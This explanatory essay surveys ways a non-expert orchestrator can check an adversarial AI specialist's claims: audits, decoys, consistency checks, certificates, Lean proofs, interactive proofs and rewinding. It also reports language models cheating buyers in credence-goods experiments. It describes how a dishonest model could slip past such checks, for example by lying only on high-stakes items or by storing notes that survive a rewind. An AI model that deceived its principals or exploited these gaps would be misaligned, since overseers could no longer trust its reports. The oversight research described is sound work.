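Das and colleagues reach the opposite result, proving that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the party that audits. The results differ because in their model the auditor commits to its audit rates before anyone makes a claim, so it can't quietly stop checking. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). A developer can commit in this way by having ordinary software draw the sample and send it to the lawyer, so that the orchestrator can't skip the check.

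An error-prone check also weakens deterrence, because penalties that sometimes fall on honest specialists make honesty less attractive relative to lying. Honest specialists make mistakes on 5% of the contracts, so the operator should base the penalty on whether errors exceed that rate or on where they occur, rather than penalizing every error.

### What a penalty can mean for a model

A fine can deter a company, but a model doesn't own money and may not remember its last task. Agarwal and colleagues treat a penalty as a training signal that makes a behaviour less likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. In their experiment, two copies of a small Qwen model played solver and auditor on programming problems. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote one test meant either to break the program or to let it pass. A separate controller adjusted the rewards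 for both during training.

The solver's rate of wrong answers fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while versions with fixed rewards stayed near 60%. On a different set of problems, the solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a version with simple fixed rewards, but it solved fewer problems because it abstained so often. Each method had only one training run. Unlike the contracts, programs also come with tests that show whether they work.

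A business that rents a specialist usually can't retrain it, but it can stop using it, withdraw its permissions or make its operator pay. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) applies a financial penalty to auditors of agent add-ons, who lose part of a deposit when they vote against the final verdict. In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors survived occasional errors, while persistently dishonest ones lost their deposits and reputations. The game-theoretic analysis considers one auditor out of 20 and assumes that the other 19 vote honestly.

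None of these penalties would deter a specialist that cares only about the $2 million contract and not about later work or its operator's money. For such a specialist L is zero, so the chance of a check has to be 100%.

### Checking one part of a claim

Checks can also depend on what the specialist says. In a 1979 model of insurance, the economist Robert Townsend studied "costly state verification", in which one party knows its own wealth and the other can pay to verify it. In the simplest version, it is best to check only when the first party reports so little wealth that it would receive money or be excused from a payment. Likewise, if an adversary would gain only from false "transferable" labels, the orchestrator can leave the "not transferable" ones unchecked.

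Even a single claim may be too large to check fully. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one aspect of a speaker's claim. Suppose the business wants to keep a supply contract if it meets at least two of three conditions: a low price, a long term and no penalty for late payment. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, so there are eight equally likely cases. The specialist knows which conditions hold but wants the business to keep the contract regardless. The lawyer has time to check only one condition.

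| Rule for keeping the contract | Average mistakes in eight cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer finds that the price is low | 2 | 25% |
| The specialist proves either a low price or a long term | 2 | 25% |
| The specialist names two conditions, and the lawyer confirms one picked by a coin toss | 1.5 | 18.75% |

Under the third rule, a good contract always passes. A contract that meets only one condition passes half the time, because the specialist must falsely claim that it meets a second, and a coin flip decides which of the two claims is checked.

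No rule can do better. A good contract with a low price and a long term looks just like a bad one with only the low price when the lawyer checks the price, and just like a bad one with only the long term when the lawyer checks the term. The chances of a mistake on these three contracts must therefore add up to at least 1. There are three such groups, and each bad contract belongs to two of them, so the total across all eight cases is at least 1.5.

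The rule works without penalties, so it is useful when nobody can punish the specialist. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are only two aspects, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, and that the listener has no reason to abandon it after hearing the claim. An orchestrator could ask a specialist to list every fact that makes a lease transferable, then have the lawyer check one at random.

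However, speakers don't always reveal more when their claims are easier to check. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a speaker who chooses how much to reveal to a large audience. When checking becomes easier for the audience, the speaker does best by revealing less, because a bold message would attract scrutiny.

### Planted questions

An orchestrator can do fewer new checks by reusing cases whose answers it already knows. It might mix 20 contracts that the lawyer has already decided in with the 400 and compare the specialist's labels with the lawyer's. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI* applies the same method to a service that manages agents. The auditor, posing as an ordinary user, registers an agent, cancels it and then tries to reach it, knowing that the service should refuse.

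To catch an adversary that lies only about the large lease, the orchestrator would need decoys of similar value, such as nine invented $2 million leases that the specialist can't tell from the real one. An adversary that lies about every large lease would then lie about all nine decoys, while one that lies about a single large lease chosen at random would pick the real one only 10% of the time.

An honest specialist would also get at least one of the nine decoys wrong 37% of the time, so a single failure still proves little. Good decoys are hard to make, because a specialist might notice that a tenant doesn't exist or that nine large leases arrived in one afternoon.

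### Questions whose answers must fit together

Some checks don't require knowing the correct answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that cannot all be right. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player, sometimes evaluated a position and its mirror image very differently, although the two are equivalent. On a scale from −1 to 1, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. At least one evaluation in each of these pairs had to be wrong, but the test could not show which.

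Their legal tests are closer to the contract example. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it switched from refusing bail to granting it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its answer, but rewording the fact it relied on most flipped half of its "no violation" answers. Rephrasing the whole question at random may therefore miss a weakness that a targeted change would expose.

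Consistency can also give an early indication of accuracy. If a specialist gives a 60% chance that a lease is transferable and a 60% chance that it is not, someone could sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, pay $1 on the one that wins, and keep 20 cents either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used this kind of guaranteed profit to score forecasts on ten logical rules. Models with fewer violations generally forecast better. The rule linking P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B) was the best guide, with a correlation of 0.92 between violations and forecasting error on one set of questions. On another set, the correlation for the rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 was −0.36, meaning that models that violated it more tended to forecast better.

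A specialist can pass several of these tests by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to obey one rule did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent with the other rules. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced most kinds of violation but raised those involving a claim and its opposite by 46% on the profit measure. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that improved both accuracy and every measured form of consistency on questions released between May and July 2026. Still, a developer can't assume that improving either accuracy or consistency will improve the other.

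### What a consistent liar can get past

A specialist that lies about the large lease being transferable can repeat the claim however the question is worded, deny the opposite and give matching probabilities. Its consistency may even make the lie more persuasive. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined how a Mistral model judged deceptive texts. When the model wrongly called a text truthful, consistency and coherence were among its most common reasons.

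The lie becomes harder to maintain when a question ties it to something the orchestrator can see, such as the wording of a clause. The orchestrator could also copy the large lease, change the names, reduce the sums, and send the copy to a fresh session of the same specialist. An adversary that lies only when the stakes are high would label the copy correctly, contradicting its answer about the original. This works only if the specialist does not recognise the lease and the changes do not affect whether it is transferable. The copy would not expose an honest misreading, which would probably appear in both answers.

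## What evidence can a specialist supply that a non-expert can check?

In a spot check, the orchestrator or its lawyer does the extra work. Sometimes the specialist can do it instead, by supplying a certificate that makes its answer easy to check. If the certificate is good enough, the specialist's motives don't matter, because a false answer would fail the check whoever gave it. Certificates this strong exist mainly in mathematics and computing. In other fields a specialist can offer only weaker evidence, such as quotations and data, and the orchestrator has to consider what the specialist may have left out.

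### Certificates that make checking cheap

Suppose a specialist says that 8,633 is not a prime number. An orchestrator that tried the primes in order would have to test 24 of them to find one that divides 8,633. If the specialist supplies the factors 89 and 97, the orchestrator can confirm the claim with a single multiplication.

A certificate can also show that the specialist has missed nothing. Suppose it says that 21 is the largest number that divides both 462 and 1,071. The orchestrator can easily confirm that 21 divides both, but a larger divisor might exist. The specialist can rule that out with one equation:

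7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

A specialist can show that 21 is the largest number that divides both 462 and 1,071 by supplying one equation, 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 also divides the left side, so it must divide 21 and cannot be larger. "No larger divisor exists" sounds as hard to check as "no clause in the lease forbids the transfer", but a non-expert can check it with one line of arithmetic. Specialists can rarely supply such a short proof for a claim about a lease.

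The orchestrator can check some answers with a random test, without extra material from the specialist. Suppose the specialist multiplies two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the specialist reports 51 instead of 50. In a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, the orchestrator picks a column of random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by the column, then A by the result, and compares this with the specialist's answer multiplied by the same column. For the column (0, 1), B gives (6, 8) and A then gives (22, 50). The specialist's matrix gives (22, 51), so the specialist's answer is wrong.

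| Random column | Using A and B | Using the specialist's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

A wrong matrix product of any size fails each test at least half the time. The random number that multiplies a wrong entry has two possible values, and at least one of them exposes the error, whatever the other random numbers are. A wrong product passes all twenty tests less than once in a million times. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty tests take at most 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the textbook way takes a billion. Checking 20 of the million entries at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one.

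The specialist must commit to its answer before it learns the column. If it knew that the column would be (1, 1), it could report 44 and 49 in the second row and pass.

People can use such tests too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example of checking a matrix product, with assumed figures for how demanding each step is. Five random tests met the example's reliability targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort did not.

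### A proof that no person could read

A formal proof in a language such as Lean is a certificate for a mathematical claim, and a program called the kernel checks it step by step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and had no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

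A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). Nobody could have read the proof in that time. They relied on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026): whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether a bug in Lean's kernel could have let a false proof through.

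Mistakes are easiest to miss in the formal statement. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the two-line version as a meaningful statement, but that version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements are much longer. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

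A proof can also be correct but prove something other than what is claimed. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

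The proof's axioms need checking too, since an author could hide the conclusion among them. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The non-expert must still trust the proof checker. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked, but built a safer checker anyway (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A bug in the software that runs the checker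 could still cause errors, so Breitner made a second version in a different programming language. The Riemann proof passed both versions, the official kernel and several checkers by other people.

An orchestrator that knew no number theory could therefore have accepted this proof even from an adversarial specialist, but it would have needed a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile an earlier AI-written proof of 13 million lines, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard also ran the code in an isolated sandbox in case it did something harmful, such as deleting files.

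Formal proof is much less useful for the contracts. A specialist could write a lease and the relevant law as formal rules and prove that the rules allow the transfer, but the orchestrator still cannot tell whether they capture what the lease means.

### Proof by questioning

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, because the reader cannot ask the author anything. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions, so it can check claims that have no known short certificate.

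Suppose a specialist says that two recordings differ, but they sound identical to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can choose one by coin toss, play it without its file name, ask the specialist which it was, and repeat the test 20 times. If the recordings were indistinguishable, the specialist would have to guess, and would get all 20 right less than once in a million attempts. Twenty correct answers can therefore convince the orchestrator that the recordings differ, even though it can't hear the difference itself.

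An interactive proof must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest specialist can convince the verifier of a true claim, at least with high probability.
- **Soundness:** no specialist can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability, however capable or dishonest it is.

Soundness gives much stronger assurance than a good track record because it covers each claim separately, including the $2 million one. Interactive proofs also work for a very wide range of problems. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long.

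Many practical systems are sound only against specialists with limited computing power. Their soundness typically depends on the assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve, which is riskier now that AI is finding faster algorithms. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated papers, still under review, that claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how long some problems must take to solve.

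### When the answer depends on human judgment

The classical methods require the whole computation in mathematical form. But a model that reviews a contract may rely on a lawyer's opinion or a web search, which nobody can write out as equations. Computer scientists call such a source an oracle, meaning that it gives answers without showing how it reached them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a serious obstacle to verifying a computation that relies on an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, a single false answer can change it, so the verifier has to check them all. Earlier work proved that no efficient method works for every computation of this kind. Debate avoids the problem, but only by assuming that one of the two debaters is honest.

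Chen and colleagues instead require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. A dishonest specialist then has to falsify more than that share to change the result, so random sampling easily finds a lie. If the result is robust to errors in 10% of the answers, for example, more than 10% must be wrong to change it, and 44 random checks would find at least one wrong answer 99% of the time, whether there were a thousand answers or a billion.

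A "transferable" label isn't robust, because one harmful clause among 50 is enough to make it false. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority view, but that would help little here. If nine lawyers judged each of the 50 clauses, a dishonest specialist could reverse the verdict on one clause by falsifying five of the 450 opinions. The verifier would have to check about 200 opinions for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, which would be harder than having one lawyer read all 50 clauses.

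An answer is more likely to be robust when the question is about the whole portfolio, such as whether most of the contracts are transferable. If 80% actually are, a few wrong labels cannot change the answer.

### Questioning a specialist from a saved state

As in a spot check, the specialist must settle its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. It could send the complete record, but the record may be enormous. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the fact that a developer can save an AI model's state and restore it later. Their method has five steps:

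1. The specialist does the computation and prepares a record of every step, including each question to the oracle and the answer. It encodes the record so that any two different records would differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the specialist's state at this point, without receiving the record.
3. The verifier asks for one small piece of the encoded record, restores the saved state, and asks for another. It repeats this as often as it needs to.
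4. From these pieces, the verifier checks that the recorded steps fit together and lead to the claimed result.
5. The verifier picks some of the oracle's recorded answers at random and puts the same questions to the oracle itself. It rejects the result if any answer differs.

Restoring the specialist to a saved state between questions prevents it from inventing each answer to fit the ones it has already given. It has no memory of the earlier questions, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, as if it were reading from a fixed document. Detectives get a similar benefit from questioning two suspects in separate rooms, and Guan and colleagues prove that the two approaches can verify the same range of problems.

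If the result would still be correct with errors in 10% of the oracle's answers, the basic version samples 18 answers in step 5. It accepts a false result at most a third of the time, and repeating it makes this chance as small as the verifier wants.

Guan and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small model that predicted the digit from only six of the image's pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the oracle on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. Across vote counts from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), the verifier queried the oracle only about 76 times, with a chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

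The savings in time were smaller. The verifier was faster than running the computation directly only with more than about seven million votes, and the specialist took about 60 times as long as the computation. These figures are pessimistic because the oracle's answers came from a table prepared in advance. Asking fewer questions would matter far more if the oracle were slow or expensive.

The experiment was also an easy case. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the vote was robust. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a specialist by sampling about as many votes itself. The method is useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the computation does more than count votes. The experiment didn't test either of these conditions.

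Outside the laboratory, the saved state may be incomplete. The guarantee fails if the specialist can store anything that survives the restoration, such as a note in a file or a message to another agent. A business that rents a specialist from another company usually can't inspect or restore the machine it runs on. The business may be able to approximate a restoration by resending the same conversation with a different final question, but the company that runs the specialist could still record the questions and link them.

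### When the evidence is secret

A specialist may have a good reason not to show its evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug. A prospective partner wants proof that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret, and anyone given a sample to test could work it out.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. Chiesa and colleagues prove that these cannot exist for every computation that depends on an oracle, even if the verifier does as much work as the computation itself. In a simplified version of their argument, a specialist claims to know a molecule that passes every test. A dishonest specialist could pick a molecule at random and send exactly the messages that an honest one would send if that molecule had passed. The verifier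 can tell the two apart only by testing the molecule, which requires learning which molecule it is. Debate has the same conflict between checking a claim and keeping the information behind it secret.

The oracle can get around this problem by signing its answers. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the partner can confirm that the results are genuine without repeating the tests, and a zero-knowledge proof can then hide the molecule. This works even when the computation isn't robust. Similarly, a lawyer could sign an opinion on each clause of a confidential lease, and a buyer could verify that the opinions together imply the lease is transferable, without seeing it.

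A digital signature saves the buyer time by proving which lawyer gave an opinion, as long as the lawyer keeps the signing key safe. The buyer still has to trust the lawyer to sign only honest opinions, and an honest opinion can be wrong. The lawyer saves no time, because they still have to judge every clause.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Most models don't naturally produce answers that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes training two models against each other. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the more powerful prover for getting the verifier to say "yes", whether or not that answer is correct.

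In one test, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's location, in effect a certificate that the verifier learned to check. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive, so an orchestrator that has only worked with honest specialists may be bad at detecting dishonest ones.

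The order of play also mattered. If the prover must choose its strategy first, it does best to send nothing informative, because the verifier would use any information against it. The verifier should therefore commit to its method of checking before it sees the case.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics in 2024. Their training made the model's solutions easier for people to check in limited time, but the model solved only 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss the legibility tax.

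*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained in the older game | 22.3% |

The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. Still, the division of labor would suit an orchestrator, which could keep its best specialist as it is and use another model to explain the answers.

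These games train the verifier as well as the prover, so a specialist with a new trick might still fool the verifier. Self-proving models use a fixed checking procedure instead. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* that a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular answer. They train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier that, on every input, has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, whichever model is trying to prove it. The trained model may still fail to prove some correct answers. An earlier version of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), demonstrated this by finding the largest number that divides two others, as in the 462 and 1,071 example.

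*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes the drawback that somebody has to design the verifier by hand. That is possible for arithmetic, but nobody has a sound procedure for checking a claim about what a lease means.

### Claims that have no proof

For most professional work, the specialist can supply only ordinary evidence. An explanation alone is weak evidence, because a model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts an explanation as evidence only when it leads to a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if a specialist says a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organizer can compare a random entry with the fixed records of speakers and rooms.

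The orchestrator should therefore ask for things that it can compare with something the specialist does not control.

| Evidence | What the orchestrator can check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted clause | The words appear in its own copy of the lease | Another clause or a law that changes their effect |
| Runnable code | The results are right for inputs it chose | Errors on other inputs |
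| Raw data | The analysis produces the reported result | Invented or discarded data |
| Replication | A second specialist reaches the same answer | A mistake that both make |

Checks work best when the specialist can't prepare for them. If the specialist wrote a program to add up the rent due under all 400 contracts, the orchestrator could work out the total for three simple contracts by hand and compare it with the program's total for the same three. The specialist's own tests would be much weaker evidence, because it could have chosen the cases that work.

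The orchestrator should ask for the original raw data files and, if possible, get them directly from whoever produced them. A laboratory's signature would show that nobody altered a result, but not that the specialist passed on every result.

Replication takes about as much work as the original task, so it makes sense mainly for high-stakes claims or a sample of the others. The second specialist should start from the original documents without seeing the first one's answer, because working from the first specialist's summary would repeat any omissions. Publishing the method makes replication easier. Rubinstein, for instance, released the scripts for checking the Riemann proof and a log of the problems that came up.

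### What to conclude from missing evidence

All of this evidence can be genuine and still mislead if the specialist omits the unfavorable parts. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a skeptical listener can sometimes overcome this problem by assuming the worst about anything the speaker withholds.

Suppose a specialist wants the orchestrator to believe that a lease is transferable. The specialist has evidence that would justify a probability of 90%, 70%, 50% or 30%, each equally likely. It can show or withhold the evidence but cannot forge it.

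If the specialist always stayed silent, the orchestrator would settle on the average, 60%. A specialist with 90% or 70% evidence would then do better to show it. Silence would now mean 50% or 30%, which average 40%, so a specialist with 50% evidence would show it too. That leaves only the 30% evidence, so the orchestrator should infer 30% from silence, and the specialist gains nothing by hiding evidence.

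The argument fails if the specialist might have no evidence to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it found nothing, in which case the right probability is 60%. A silent specialist may then have nothing to hide, and the orchestrator should assign a probability of about 53%. A specialist whose evidence supports 30% or 50% will now stay silent, and the orchestrator can't tell it apart from one that found nothing. The orchestrator can reduce this problem by finding out what the specialist had access to. A specialist can easily evade the question "Did you find anything relevant?", but an orchestrator that knows the lease has three annexes can ask for all three.

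The specialist must also be able to disclose its evidence with little effort or harm to itself. The owner of a secret molecule has a good reason to withhold its structure even if every test went well, so the orchestrator can infer little about the results from the owner's silence. The orchestrator must also know which answer the specialist favors, or it won't know which assumption is the worst one.

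Even when all these conditions hold, the listener has to notice that something is missing. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not skeptical enough of senders who stayed silent, and that senders took advantage by hiding bad results. An orchestrator that reads only a specialist's final message could easily make the same mistake.

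Partial disclosure is harder to notice than silence. If a specialist runs ten tests of a worthless product, and each has a 5% chance of a favorable result by luck, the specialist has a 40% chance of getting at least one favorable result to report. The orchestrator can make selective reporting harder by agreeing on the list of tests beforehand and requiring a result for each.

A specialist's failure to supply checkable evidence should count against it only to the extent that an honest specialist could have supplied it. Suppose an orchestrator is 95% confident in each label before asking for evidence, and no specialist can produce evidence for a wrong label. If a lease is not transferable, an honest specialist can point to the clause that blocks the transfer perhaps 90% of the time. When a specialist labels a lease non-transferable but cannot point to such a clause, the orchestrator's confidence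 in that label should fall from 95% to about 66%. If a lease is transferable, conclusive evidence such as the landlord's written consent may exist only 20% of the time, so its absence should lower confidence only to about 94%.

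## Can payment, liability and competition keep a specialist honest?

When a specialist cannot prove that its answer is right, a buyer may still be able to set the specialist's pay so that cheating is no more profitable than honesty. Economists have mostly studied this with human experts, such as mechanics and doctors. In their experiments, making sellers responsible for the result worked well. Giving buyers proof of the work done helped much less than theory predicts. Competition lowered prices, as expected, but did little to stop cheating.

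### Services that buyers cannot judge even afterwards

A driver whose car runs again after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new engine on the bill. Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such services credence goods in 1973, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can cheat the buyer: undertreatment, or doing too little to fix the problem; overtreatment, or doing more than the problem requires; and overcharging, or billing for work that was not done. A legal specialist could likewise skim a lease that needs a full review, fully review one that needs only a glance, or bill for annexes it never opened.

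The buyer normally notices only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't run.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market can prevent wasteful treatment at no cost under a few conditions. Buyers must be alike, and each buyer must have the seller who diagnosed the problem fix it. The market also needs either liability, meaning the seller must solve the problem, or verifiability, meaning the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided and pays only for that one.

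Suppose a working car is worth $10 to its owner. Half of all faults need a small repair, which costs the mechanic $2, and half need a big one, which costs $6 and also fixes small faults. The mechanic posts a price for each repair in advance. With neither rule, the mechanic earns the most by always making the small repair and charging for the big one. With liability, the mechanic makes the right repair but still charges for the big one, which is unfair to some owners but involves no unnecessary work.

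With verifiability, the mechanic's behavior depends on the profit from each repair:

| Prices (small, big) | Profit on small repair | Profit on big repair | What the mechanic does | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, $8 | $4 | $2 | Always the small repair | −$1 |
| $3, $8 | $1 | $2 | Always the big repair | $2 |
| $3, $7 | $1 | $1 | The repair the car needs | $5 |

Owners who understand this will go only to mechanics with equal mark-ups, so mechanics will post them. The argument depends on owners knowing the mechanic's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that a mechanic who earns the same either way will be honest.

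### What happened in the laboratory

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested this theory on 936 students, with the costs and values from the example. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. The experiment had 16 versions, with different combinations of liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation, meaning buyers could recognize a seller they had used before.

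The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade each market achieved. Theory predicted 100% for every market with liability, verifiability or both.

| Rule | One seller per buyer | Competing sellers | Competing sellers with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 88% | 93% |

Liability had almost all the effect that theory predicted, although sellers without competitors still overcharged in 75% of the cases where they could. Verifiability had no effect when each buyer faced one seller. Sellers posted equal mark-ups only about 4% of the time. Their most common prices were 6 and 8, which would have split the gains evenly if sellers had been honest but made undertreatment more profitable. They undertreated 60% of the buyers who needed the expensive service, and buyers would have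 earned more by staying out of the market.

Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade, but when neither rule applied, sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers with a big problem. Reputation mainly affected billing. With one seller per buyer and neither rule, it cut overcharging from 88% to 62% but left undertreatment about the same.

### Taxis, computers and dentists

Field experiments show that sellers adjust their cheating to what they think the buyer knows. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) had three men with GPS loggers take 174 taxi rides in Athens, traveling the same routes a minute or two apart. One named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. Drivers took detours twice as long with the two who said they did not know the city as with the one who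 did not say this. They overcharged 19% of the English speakers, who presumably did not know the Greek tariff, but only 7% of the Greek speakers. The early version of the study also found more cheating of passengers who looked rich, but this finding does not appear in the version that Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) published.

Who pays also matters. Researchers sent undercover customers to 61 Austrian repair shops with computers that had the same planted fault, a bad memory module, and half of the customers mentioned that they had insurance, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay.

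In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference, so competition did little here either. Some of the dentists may have been mistaken, which is much less likely when a taxi driver takes a detour.

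### Language models as sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of the laboratory game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, as the seller. The model tended to cheat even without instructions about its goals, and it almost always cheated when told to maximize its own payoff. When copies of the model also played the buyers, none bought without liability and all bought with it. Human sellers in the same game were more honest, and only about 30% cheated even one buyer.

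A weak point in the theory of equal mark-ups is that they remove the gain from cheating but do not reward honesty, so any other tendency in the seller can decide which service it provides. In Erlei's study, Claude received data from human markets and then posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it a profit of 2 on either service. It provided the cheap service every time, although honesty would have earned just as much. When Dulleck and colleagues' human sellers posted equal mark-ups under verifiability with no competition, they overtreated in 40% of the cases where the cheap service was enough. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* attributes verifiability's poor results to sellers who care about fairness or total gains as well as profit.

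In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the game over 16 rounds with GPT-5.1 as every buyer and seller. The sellers always competed. The table again shows the share of possible gains that each market achieved.

| Seller's instructions | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
| Maximize own payoff | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
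| Care only about fairness | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| Maximize joint payoff | 87% | 85% | 95% | 84% |

The seller's instructions mattered far more than the rules. Sellers in the first two rows undertreated at least 87% of the buyers with a big problem, compared with at most 13% in the last two. Buyers did little to discipline sellers because they looked for low prices and ignored the profit margins, which would have revealed the sellers' incentives. Reputation helped in one row and hurt in the next, so a developer could not count on it. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single rounds, where it brought every buyer into the market.

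Erlei and Meub contrast these results with human markets, where they say verifiability consistently improves efficiency. The 2011 experiment supports this only when sellers compete. Even with competition, Erlei's one-round test on people found almost no benefit. Markets reached 65% of their maximum income with verifiability and 61% without it.

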